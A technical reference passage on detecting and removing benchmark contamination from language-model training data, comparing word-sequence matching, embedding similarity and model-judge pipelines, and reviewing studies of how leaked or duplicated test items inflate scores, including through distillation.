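Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the problem, such as spacing, capital letters and the markup for formulas. Some data needs further changes. For theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, *daVinci-Prover* (2026) also deletes the comments and the proof, and replaces the theorem's name with a placeholder so that two copies under different names match.

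Recurring text such as formatting instructions should also go, because it gives thousands of unrelated problems a long run of words in common.

The developer also has to decide which part of a training example to search. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reads only the user's message or the prompt, where a benchmark question would normally be. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, joins all the messages in a conversation, including the model's answers and the output of its tools. This takes in more irrelevant text, but it can find a test question that appears only in an answer.

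Mistakes in the text search are easy to overlook because the search simply returns no matches. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team's first version of the search failed on the reading test SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions about a passage. A developer can catch such errors by planting a few items from each benchmark in the data and checking that the search finds them.

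### Counting shared word sequences

Let Gₙ(x) be the set of all sequences of n consecutive words in a text x. The overlap between a training item t and a benchmark question b is

overlap(t, b) = |Gₙ(t) ∩ Gₙ(b)| / |Gₙ(b)|.

The overlap score is the share of the question's sequences that also occur in the training item. Because the denominator counts only the question's sequences, a complete copy of the question scores 1 even inside a long document.

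The bakery question has 20 words, so it contains 18 sequences of three words, 13 of eight and 8 of thirteen. The table gives its overlap with four of the invented variants.

| Training item | n = 3 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy ("apiece" for "each") | 15/18 (83%) | 5/13 (38%) | 0/8 |
| Takings problem | 11/18 (61%) | 2/13 (15%) | 0/8 |
| New-numbers problem | 9/18 (50%) | 1/13 (8%) | 0/8 |
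| Orchard problem | 0/18 | 0/13 | 0/8 |

*Rufus-Air* takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them. A rule like this would keep all four variants, including the near copy. With three-word phrases, it would flag the first three variants, but many unrelated problems also contain phrases like "how many rolls".

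The search misses the near copy because the question is so short. Replacing one word changes at most n of the n-word sequences, which for n = 8 is 8 of the bakery question's 13. A 200-word question has 193 such sequences, so replacing one word would leave 96% of them intact. But if a paraphrase changes at least every eighth word, no eight-word sequence stays intact, however long the question is.

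*MeditronFO* (2026), a pipeline for clinical language models, avoids the problem with short questions by deciding in two steps. A training item becomes a candidate for removal if it shares a single sequence of eight tokens with a benchmark item. The pipeline then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the training item if their normalised difference is at most 0.5. The near copy differs in one word of 20, so it would almost certainly be removed. The orchard problem would never become a candidate because it shares no eight-token sequence with the benchmark item.

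### What K2-Horizon found, and what it could not find

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports a very large search of this kind, covering the training data of six open models, most of it for pretraining. The developers adapted decon, the Allen Institute's search tool, and raised the match length from five tokens to eight.

The program looks up each eight-token sequence of a document in an index of benchmark text. When it finds a match, it extends it token by token and scores the overlap. Rare sequences raise the score more than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. A document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

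The search removed 88,625 documents, with 197,149 matches to benchmark items. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. The search found no copies of AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond. The highest match rate, 0.026% of documents, was in a part of the pretraining corpus that imitates fine-tuning data. The team had not finished removing the matching documents from that part when it compiled the total. Those documents and the ones from an Arabic corpus add another 8,462.

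About 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95, so they were nearly exact copies. This does not show that most leaks are exact copies, because the method detects few others. The K2 Team states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items.

The team scanned the data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on another benchmark would have to run a separate check.

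### Matches that are not leaks

Word matching also flags harmless text. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a manual check of all 73 benchmark items that overlapped with the training data. Of these matches, 31 (42%) were coincidences. In 26 of them the shared text was legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute, and in the other five it was a well-known piece of culture or literature.

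Another 23 were past exam questions that exam-preparation websites had republished. A source filter is likely to miss these leaks because the source ID is for the website. The remaining 19 overlapped with other datasets. The clearest leak was a bar exam question whose invented facts, including the names, reappeared almost word for word in a synthetic instruction.

False matches can remove a large share of a multilingual dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports removing 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.4%) in one multilingual fine-tuning set and attributes most of these removals to false positives. It reports removing only 47 of the 219,223 examples in another multilingual set. Counting removals by source makes such outliers visible, so someone can read a sample of the flagged examples before deleting them.

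A minimum length helps prevent false matches between generic statements. *daVinci-Prover* accepts a match between formal theorems automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, the complete statement must match and contain at least 12 content tokens.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v agree in direction:

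cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

An embedding search has a good chance of finding the orchard problem, even though it shares no three-word sequence with the bakery question. But the search can also rate different problems as similar because they have the same topic or style. A lower similarity threshold catches more rewritten problems but also produces more of these false matches.

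In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured both errors on 16 public collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The search compared the collections' 1.67 million items with six benchmarks, including MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2025. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing similarity scores. The middle columns of the table come from 146 of those pairs, which Xin held out for a final test. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real leaks, and recall is the share of known leaks that the rule flagged.

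| Rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed from all 16 collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Shared word sequences | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Model as judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

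Each rule also includes the exact matches, and the three cosine rules include the word-sequence matches. Recall counts only leaks that at least one search method shortlisted, so true recall is probably lower.

No cosine threshold did well on both measures. The best threshold also changed with the data. A threshold of 0.90 had a precision of 67% on these pairs, but only 22% on the 448 pairs that Xin set aside for choosing a threshold. A threshold that worked for one collection is therefore a poor guide for another. Changing the embedding model can also shift the scale of the similarity scores.

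The 0.80 rule removed 59 of the 80 training items in a separate sample, and the reviewers judged 52 of these removals (88%) wrong. That figure depends partly on the definition of a leak. Xin treats a problem with the same template and new numbers as a different problem, so deleting the new-numbers version of the bakery question would count as an error. The same deletion would be correct under the functional test of Spiesberger and colleagues. Still, the 0.80 rule deleted less than 1% of the 1.67 million items, and a developer with plenty of data and no budget for a judge could reasonably accept that loss.

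### Adding a judge

A language model judge can tell a reworded problem from one that only shares its topic, but running it on every pair would take too much compute. Xin's data has about 3.3 billion possible pairs, which the methods that need less compute reduced to 21,796 candidates.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues introduced this combination in 2023. For each test question, their program retrieves the k training items with the most similar embeddings and has a language model check each one. The embedding threshold can be loose because the language model rejects false matches, but the model checks only the items that the embedding search retrieves.

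NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 pipeline is a recent and well-documented version. It checks post-training data, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, against 30 benchmarks in four stages:

1. **Normalisation.** The program reduces each sample to its problem statement and strips recurring templates.
2. **Candidate retrieval.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question. One score is the overlap of 8-word and 13-word sequences. The other is the highest cosine similarity between any two 512-byte pieces of the texts, which helps to find a short question inside a long one. For each question the program keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each separate score.
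3. **Verification.** A pair goes to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or its word overlap at least 0.5. The judge gives a one-sentence reason, a label and a severity from 0 to 4.
4. **Removal.** The program deletes a sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3.

Nobody knows which real samples are leaks, so NVIDIA tested the judge on leaks it had planted. It transformed questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks for agents at a computer's command line) and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, each at four strengths. The changes included typing errors, cropping, translation and paraphrase. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations, so that the judge couldn't recognise its own style. NVIDIA mixed these variants with unchanged questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

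The judge found 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1% of the GPQA variants, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 harmless questions. With thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms, word overlap alone found about a quarter of the variants, and embeddings alone found 61.2% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 47.4% of the GPQA variants.

The tiny false-alarm rate is slightly optimistic because the harmless questions came from other benchmarks, so few of them would have been closely related to a test question. Xin's sample contains many such closely related questions, which are more likely to cause false alarms. Xin's judge-based rule also did well on that sample, with no confirmed errors, but it made only six removals.

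On the real data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. Of these, 14,793 were for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for reinforcement learning. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked. In MATH-500, they matched a quarter of the questions.

### How many leaks might remain

The planted variants allow a rough estimate of what the pipeline missed. If the judge catches a share r of all leaks and the pipeline removed R samples, the number left is

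R × (1 − r) / r.

With r = 0.875 this gives 20,671 × 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 3,000 samples, and with r = 0.791 it gives about 5,500.

This assumes that real leaks resemble the planted ones, and the answer changes a lot if they don't. NVIDIA also reports recall for each type of change, with all three signals combined. The table repeats the calculation for cases where the real leaks are all of one type.

| If all real leaks were | Recall on the two benchmarks | Leaks remaining |
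|---|---|---|
| Like the planted mixture | 87.5% and 79.1% | 3,000 to 5,500 |
| Paraphrases | 97.2% and 93.2% | 600 to 1,500 |
| Translations | 94.7% and 79.4% | 1,200 to 5,400 |
| More abstract versions | 73.6% and 65.0% | 7,400 to 11,100 |

The last row is probably too high, because some of the most abstract versions may be harmless.

Every row also has an error in the other direction, because the recall figures assume that each leak reaches the judge. The pipeline sends the judge at most 24 samples per benchmark question and keeps any further copies without checking them. It removed about 11 samples per matched question on average, so a widely copied question could well have reached the limit, unless NVIDIA applies the limit separately to each part of the data. Running the pipeline again on the cleaned data would test this. If the second run removed many more copies of the same questions,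 the limit was too low.

### A deeper search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues found much more overlap when they searched for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's public training data. They embedded all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item and each of five datasets, they took 100 of the closest matches. One model judged the pairs, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged.

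They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task. They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would remove:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
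| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. These are mostly text-matching methods, and none uses a judge like NVIDIA's, so the result doesn't show that every content search would fail. The Olmo team had also already searched part of this data with n-grams, so some of the remaining pairs are ones that such a search misses.

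The broad definition of a duplicate explains much of the 76% and 100%. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type:

| Relation between training item and test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or natural language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The opposite problem, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
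| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first three rows cover pairs that state the same problem in different words. These rows make up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The share of test items with such a duplicate can't be calculated from these figures, because one item can have several pairs.

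One published MBPP pair shows how broad the definition is. The test task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training task asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A solver who replaces each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 can use the same algorithm for both. Thinking of this replacement is arguably the main difficulty of the test task, and the training task doesn't teach it.

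Other MBPP tasks are standard exercises, such as calculating the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers from a list. Any large collection of code will contain them even if nobody copied the benchmark, and in that case a source filter has nothing to trace.

Search depth matters as well. If Spiesberger and colleagues had checked only the closest match, they would have found duplicates for 28% of the CodeForces problems instead of 76%. Part of that increase must be real, because a duplicate can easily rank below dozens of texts on the same topic. But every extra pair is also another chance for a false alarm. With 500 pairs per problem, a process that wrongly accepted one pair in 1,000 would find a false duplicate for

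1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of the problems that have no real one. In the validation test, the first judge never accepted an unrelated CodeForces pair, but it saw only 23 of them, ten times each. That is too few to rule out an error rate of this size.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge misses some real duplicates and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data. This is plausible for the total number of duplicate pairs, but it holds for the share of test items with at least one duplicate only if the judge very rarely labels non-duplicates as duplicates.

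A deep search with a frontier model as judge would be expensive for most developers. As a cheaper option, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models on the judge's labels. On held-out pairs, the judge had also labeled as duplicates about 97% of the pairs these models flagged. The models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones.

### Exact copies in the reinforcement-learning data

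The same search found a much simpler failure in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. Among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, at least 70% were in the training data. The Olmo team reports a score on this test.

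Even a basic n-gram search of that dataset should have found the puzzles. *Olmo 3* describes concentrating its decontamination on midtraining and the extension to longer texts, on the grounds that models memorise most near the end of training. The puzzles were in data for a later stage, which may explain why the search missed them. It doesn't explain how they got into the data, which a source ID for each puzzle would have helped to establish. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

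The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The evidence for this is weak, because the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the preceding stage, where they found no copies.

### Running both passes

It makes sense to run the source filter first because it takes almost no compute and leaves fewer items for the embedding model and judge to process. It also removes descendants that a text search handles badly, such as heavily abstracted rewrites. Zhao and colleagues use the same order for their biomedical articles.

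The text search then covers items whose source records are wrong, incomplete, or correct but don't reveal the link to the benchmark. These include the theatre problem, exam questions on a preparation website, and test questions that the generator model reproduced from its training data.

The items the source filter dropped are useful for testing the text search because they are real descendants of test questions, whereas NVIDIA had to plant artificial ones. Shen and colleagues could run a text search on MindLoom's 579 dropped records and count how many it finds. Someone would have to read the records it misses, because some, like the tray problem, may no longer resemble the test.

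Text matches can reveal gaps in the blocklist. If 40 generated items match SciBench questions and all 40 have the source ID "MMLU-Pro", then MMLU-Pro probably inherited questions from SciBench. The developer can then trace every MMLU-Pro question to its origin, which will also catch copies that the text search missed.

Developers can also use provenance records to extend a single match to related items. *daVinci-Prover* treats a recorded link to a benchmark as a confirmed match, just like identical text. For each confirmed match, it removes the whole parent example, including every piece cut from it and every repeated copy. This removed at most 0.034% of the training corpus. The equivalent rule for synthetic data starts from the seed. If the search shows that the theatre problem duplicates a test question, the developer adds the theatre problem to the blocklist and drops everything generated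 from it.

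## How much the missed overlap raises scores

Some items equivalent to test questions will probably get past both the source filter and the text search. NVIDIA's pipeline may have missed several thousand. Researchers have deliberately added such items to training data to measure how much they raise scores.

### Whole tests in new words

In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed how large the effect can get by fine-tuning open models from Meta on a reworded test and scoring them on the original. They used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword each question, and to reword it again if a search for shared word sequences still matched it to the original. For MMLU, training ran for 16 epochs, or 16 passes through the data.

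| Model | Test | Before | After training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores put the 13-billion-parameter models on a par with GPT-4, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on translated tasks also raised scores, though by less. CodeLlama 13B reached 48.2% on HumanEval, a Python test, after training on C versions of the test's tasks.

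On MMLU and GSM8K, the untrained models had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones had none. This should have favoured the untrained models, so it doesn't explain the gains.

A developer is unlikely to train on a whole reworded test by accident. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more diluted leak. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another trained on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones and three exact copies of six whole benchmarks. The leak raised the average score on the six benchmarks from 42.5% to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many as the first copy used, raised it to 61.2%, so the leak produced more than half as much improvement as the extra clean data.

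On AIME 2025, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, so the model still got 60% of the questions wrong even though its training data contained each of them three times. In the worked example near the start, I assumed 95% accuracy on leaked items, which is probably far too high for questions this hard.

### Training on half a benchmark

These experiments tested the models only on questions that had leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues also measured scores on the rest of the benchmark. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

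One of the benchmarks was the murder-mystery part of MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Each of its 250 stories is based on a tree of facts, and the model must decide which of two suspects is the murderer. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers had GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories (colours became shapes, for example). For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and had Claude write different Python solutions.

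The last column of the table gives the score on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. This score should also rise if the model has learned something general.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | 66.0% (whole test) | – | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
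| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | 36.9% (whole test) | – | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP | No fine-tuning | 46.4% (whole test) | – | 55.3% |
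| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points. The model had no answers to memorise for the unseen half, so memorisation can't explain this. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, largely by imitating its teacher. The student reached about 86–87% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, and 81–83% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

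A within-benchmark gain is a rise in score on a benchmark's unseen items that comes from training on duplicates of its other items. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that only real duplicates produce one, since training on merely similar texts did not help. For MuSR, this control is weaker than it sounds. The similar texts were the closest matches in Olmo's training data, but their cosine similarity to the test items was at most about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery among them. A better control would be new mysteries that come from the same story generator but duplicate no test item. If training on those also raised the score by 20 points, practice with the format would be enough to explain the gain.

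The results on ZebraLogic were very different. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that the altered puzzles and their solutions were too different from the real test. Olmo had also trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment, so it had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles.

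On MBPP, exact copies mostly taught the model the answers to the copied tasks. Semantic duplicates had a smaller effect on the seen half but seem to have helped on the unseen half too, where scores rose by 7.2 points. That gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is somewhat firmer, at a little over two standard errors.

### A smaller dose

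In those experiments the duplicates made up the whole training set. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second set with a dose closer to what they had found in real data. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP task, about 40% were semantic duplicates of it. This works out at

0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004,

or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item.

The experiment applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo's post-training data contains no duplicates of it. The original training set had 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated version, semantic duplicates replaced 500 of these, with four duplicates for each of 125 seen mysteries. A third version contained 500 exact copies. The experiment fine-tuned three base models on each version for ten epochs. The table gives their accuracy on the unseen half of the mysteries.

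| Model | Before | Clean data, epoch 10 | Semantic duplicates, epoch 10 | Exact copies, epoch 10 | Lead of semantic duplicates over clean data, epoch 5 | Same lead, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | −0.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 12.6 | 11.4 |

At epoch 10 all three leads are statistically significant, but Olmo's is the least convincing (p = 0.037). It was absent at epoch 5 and appeared partly because the clean run's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated model's score at epoch 10 is only 5 points above the clean run's score at epoch 5. Each mystery has two suspects, so the clean run's 51.0% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

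The dose is probably too high for accidental contamination of a difficult benchmark. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks have many natural duplicates, and most of those duplicates are looser matches than the close retellings used for MuSR. After ten epochs, the model had also trained on a duplicate of each seen mystery 40 times.

For data generated from benchmark seeds, however, 500 in 10,000 is quite realistic. Before filtering, 5.1% of MindLoom's records came from the three blocked benchmarks. Because these records were spread over three benchmarks and some had changed a lot during generation, their effect on each score might have been smaller than in this experiment.

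### Why the inflation formula falls short

The formula near the start of this reference assumes that a leak helps only on the leaked items. With within-benchmark gains, a second term is needed. Let f be the leaked share of the test, a the gain on leaked items and b the gain on the others. Then

inflation = f · a + (1 − f) · b.

The second term can easily be larger than the first. In the 500-item example, the leaked 6% inflated the score by 2.1 points. If the leak had also raised the model's score on the other 94% by 5 points, the total inflation would have been 2.1 + 4.7 = 6.8 points.

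The gain on the other items is also hard to notice. A developer who knows which items leaked might compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest, then use the original formula to estimate how much the leak raised the score. The smaller-dose experiment includes a clean run, so it shows how far off this estimate would be. Half the test leaked in that experiment, so f = 0.5.

| Model at epoch 10 | Seen half | Unseen half | Estimate from the original formula | Actual inflation of the whole score |
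|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 3.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.6% | 68.9% | 2.4 points | 11.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.6% | 74.7% | 1.5 points | 13.4 points |

The estimate misses at least three quarters of the inflation in every case because it uses scores on the unseen half as a clean baseline, even though the leak has raised those scores too.

This weakens the case for blocking individual items. Removing every tested question and its descendants reduces f to zero, but b can remain if the training data contains other questions from the same source. MindLoom excludes the MATH-500 questions, but examples made from other MATH problems make up 9.5% of its training file, almost twice the share of duplicates in the MuSR experiment.

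No one has measured how much these examples raise the MATH-500 score. I expect less than 10 points, because MATH problems vary far more than mysteries built to one pattern, and the base models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics. The effect on a comparison depends on what the competing training sets contain. The DeepSeek V3.2 solutions that Shen and colleagues use as a baseline contain an even larger share of MATH problems, so training on them gives at least as much practice of the same kind.

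A text search can miss siblings of test questions, because a sibling need not match any test question. Source IDs identify siblings, which is a good reason to block whole datasets where the pool is large enough without them. When only a few siblings remain, as with the estimated 41 SciBench descendants in MindLoom, the effect is probably much smaller. Those descendants make up 0.4% of the file, and none of these experiments tested a share that small.

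### Are the gains real learning?

The argument that models are supposed to learn from practice also applies to within-benchmark gains, since a model that solves 87% of mysteries it has never seen has learned to solve such mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues partly agree, writing that benchmark gains are confounded, "not that they are illusory". But they object that the skill is narrow, because it raises the score on one benchmark and not on others that should need the same ability.

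Their evidence for this is weak. Olmo scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is the only one of the three that tests a closely related skill at a suitable difficulty, and the score on it rose. Qwen3's TrueDetective score also rose modestly in the smaller-dose experiment.

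Some evidence from synthetic training data suggests that overlap does raise scores. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) studied evol-instruct, a set of 110,000 programming prompts with model-written answers. They found many prompts equivalent to HumanEval tasks. Adding the set to the fine-tuning data for Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, raised the model's HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 programming tasks that Cohere had newly written, did not change.

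One would expect this if the data taught the model HumanEval's tasks and little else. But LBPP is also harder by design, since its writers had to come up with problems that a strong model couldn't solve. Practice on easy tasks might improve a model's programming without raising its LBPP score. Matton and colleagues leave open whether HumanEval leaked into the data or whether short, self-contained programming tasks are so few that a large dataset covers most of them.

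I think the gains are mostly real but narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. If one developer's training data contains hundreds of MuSR-style mysteries and another's contains none, the difference in their models' MuSR scores is a poor guide to which model reasons better over other long texts.

### Leakage through the generator model

Knowledge of a benchmark can also come from the generator model. If the generator was trained on the benchmark, it might reproduce a question or use a memorized answer in a solution. Even its answers to unrelated prompts may help a student model on that benchmark. In every case, the provenance record would correctly list an allowed seed.

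Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on GPQA Diamond itself, until it answered 95% of the questions correctly. They then trained a student on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, without showing it any GPQA questions. The student minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

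L = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft.

L_hard measures how far the student's output is from the correct answer to the medical question, and L_soft measures how far it is from the teacher's scores for the answer options.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, an old model far too small to work through graduate-level science. Without a teacher, it scored 25.8% on GPQA Diamond, about as well as guessing. After distillation it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1. It reached 69.2% when the training questions came from RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, and 49.0% with only 500 medical questions. Even after the researchers replaced the medical answer options with random characters, it reached 56.6%.

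Larger and more modern students gained much less from the leak. Llama 3.2 models with one or three billion parameters scored between 30% and 39%. The method also trains the student on the teacher's score for every option, which provides far more information than a synthetic dataset would. The same is true of *Training on the Test Model* (2024), which found a similar leak in models that rank search results. Some students of a contaminated teacher in that study beat normally trained models by over 10 points on a standard ranking measure.

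Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether a teacher model's text alone is enough to raise a student's score. They fine-tuned two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, on the main GPQA set, then had each answer 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They trained students from the same model family on these answers, and other students on 3,000 number sequences written by the same teachers. They then tested all the students on GPQA Diamond.

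| Student | Before | After the teacher's answers | After the teacher's number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-4B | 29.3% | 35.9% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| Average | 26.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |

Any further training might change a score a little, so the researchers repeated the experiment for Qwen3-0.6B with a teacher that had not trained on GPQA. This teacher's answers to the Dolly questions produced no gain, compared with 5.1 points from the contaminated teacher, but its number sequences produced a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 from the contaminated teacher.

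GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the contaminated teacher's advantage was 10 questions with ordinary text and 3 with number sequences. Most results also come from a single training run. I find the evidence for leakage through ordinary text fairly persuasive because all four students improved by 6 to 13 questions, but the evidence for number sequences is too weak to rely on.

Training a teacher on a benchmark's training split may also raise its students' scores on the test split. In the same study, other teachers trained only on the official training split of ARC-Challenge. When Qwen3-0.6B trained on one such teacher's answers to the Dolly questions, its ARC test score rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. Its score fell slightly when the teacher was uncontaminated. The Gemma students' scores barely changed, although Gemma-4B already scored 89% and had little room to improve.

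Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, give some reason to expect less leakage. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web texts and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student using the same texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, could reproduce the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that an ordinary fine-tuned model of the student's size had not. The student memorised only 18 of these, or 0.9%.

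That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Students that learned from teacher-written text picked up 2.7 times as many texts that only the teacher had memorised, though this is still a small share. But reciting 50 tokens is much harder than choosing the right one of four answers, so a student that can't recite them could still have an advantage on a multiple-choice benchmark.

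MindLoom's generator is DeepSeek V3.2, while the trained models belong to the Qwen family. This difference may reduce the risk, since the GPQA experiments used teachers and students from the same family, and earlier work on number sequences found that the effect requires a shared base model. But DeepSeek could still write a memorized answer into a solution. The comparison with the DeepSeek baseline is less vulnerable than the scores themselves, because the same generator wrote both training sets.

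A source filter can't remove this kind of leak without blocking the generator, and therefore the whole dataset. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji suggest using a teacher whose training data is known. If that isn't practical, others can at least see from the generator field in the provenance record which model to suspect.

### Whether exposure fades

Models forget some of what they have seen, so a leak early in training may no longer matter by the end. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data and held out 10,000 others for comparison. They measured training in "Chinchillas", each about 20 tokens per model parameter. Many recent models train for more than ten Chinchillas.

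A model with 1.6 billion parameters was trained on one Chinchilla of data with the questions scattered throughout. It correctly answered 52.1% of the questions that were not in its training data, 67.6% of those that appeared four times, and 95.4% of those that appeared 144 times. In another experiment, a much smaller model was trained on the questions early and then on five more Chinchillas of clean data. After that, even the questions repeated 144 times gave no advantage.

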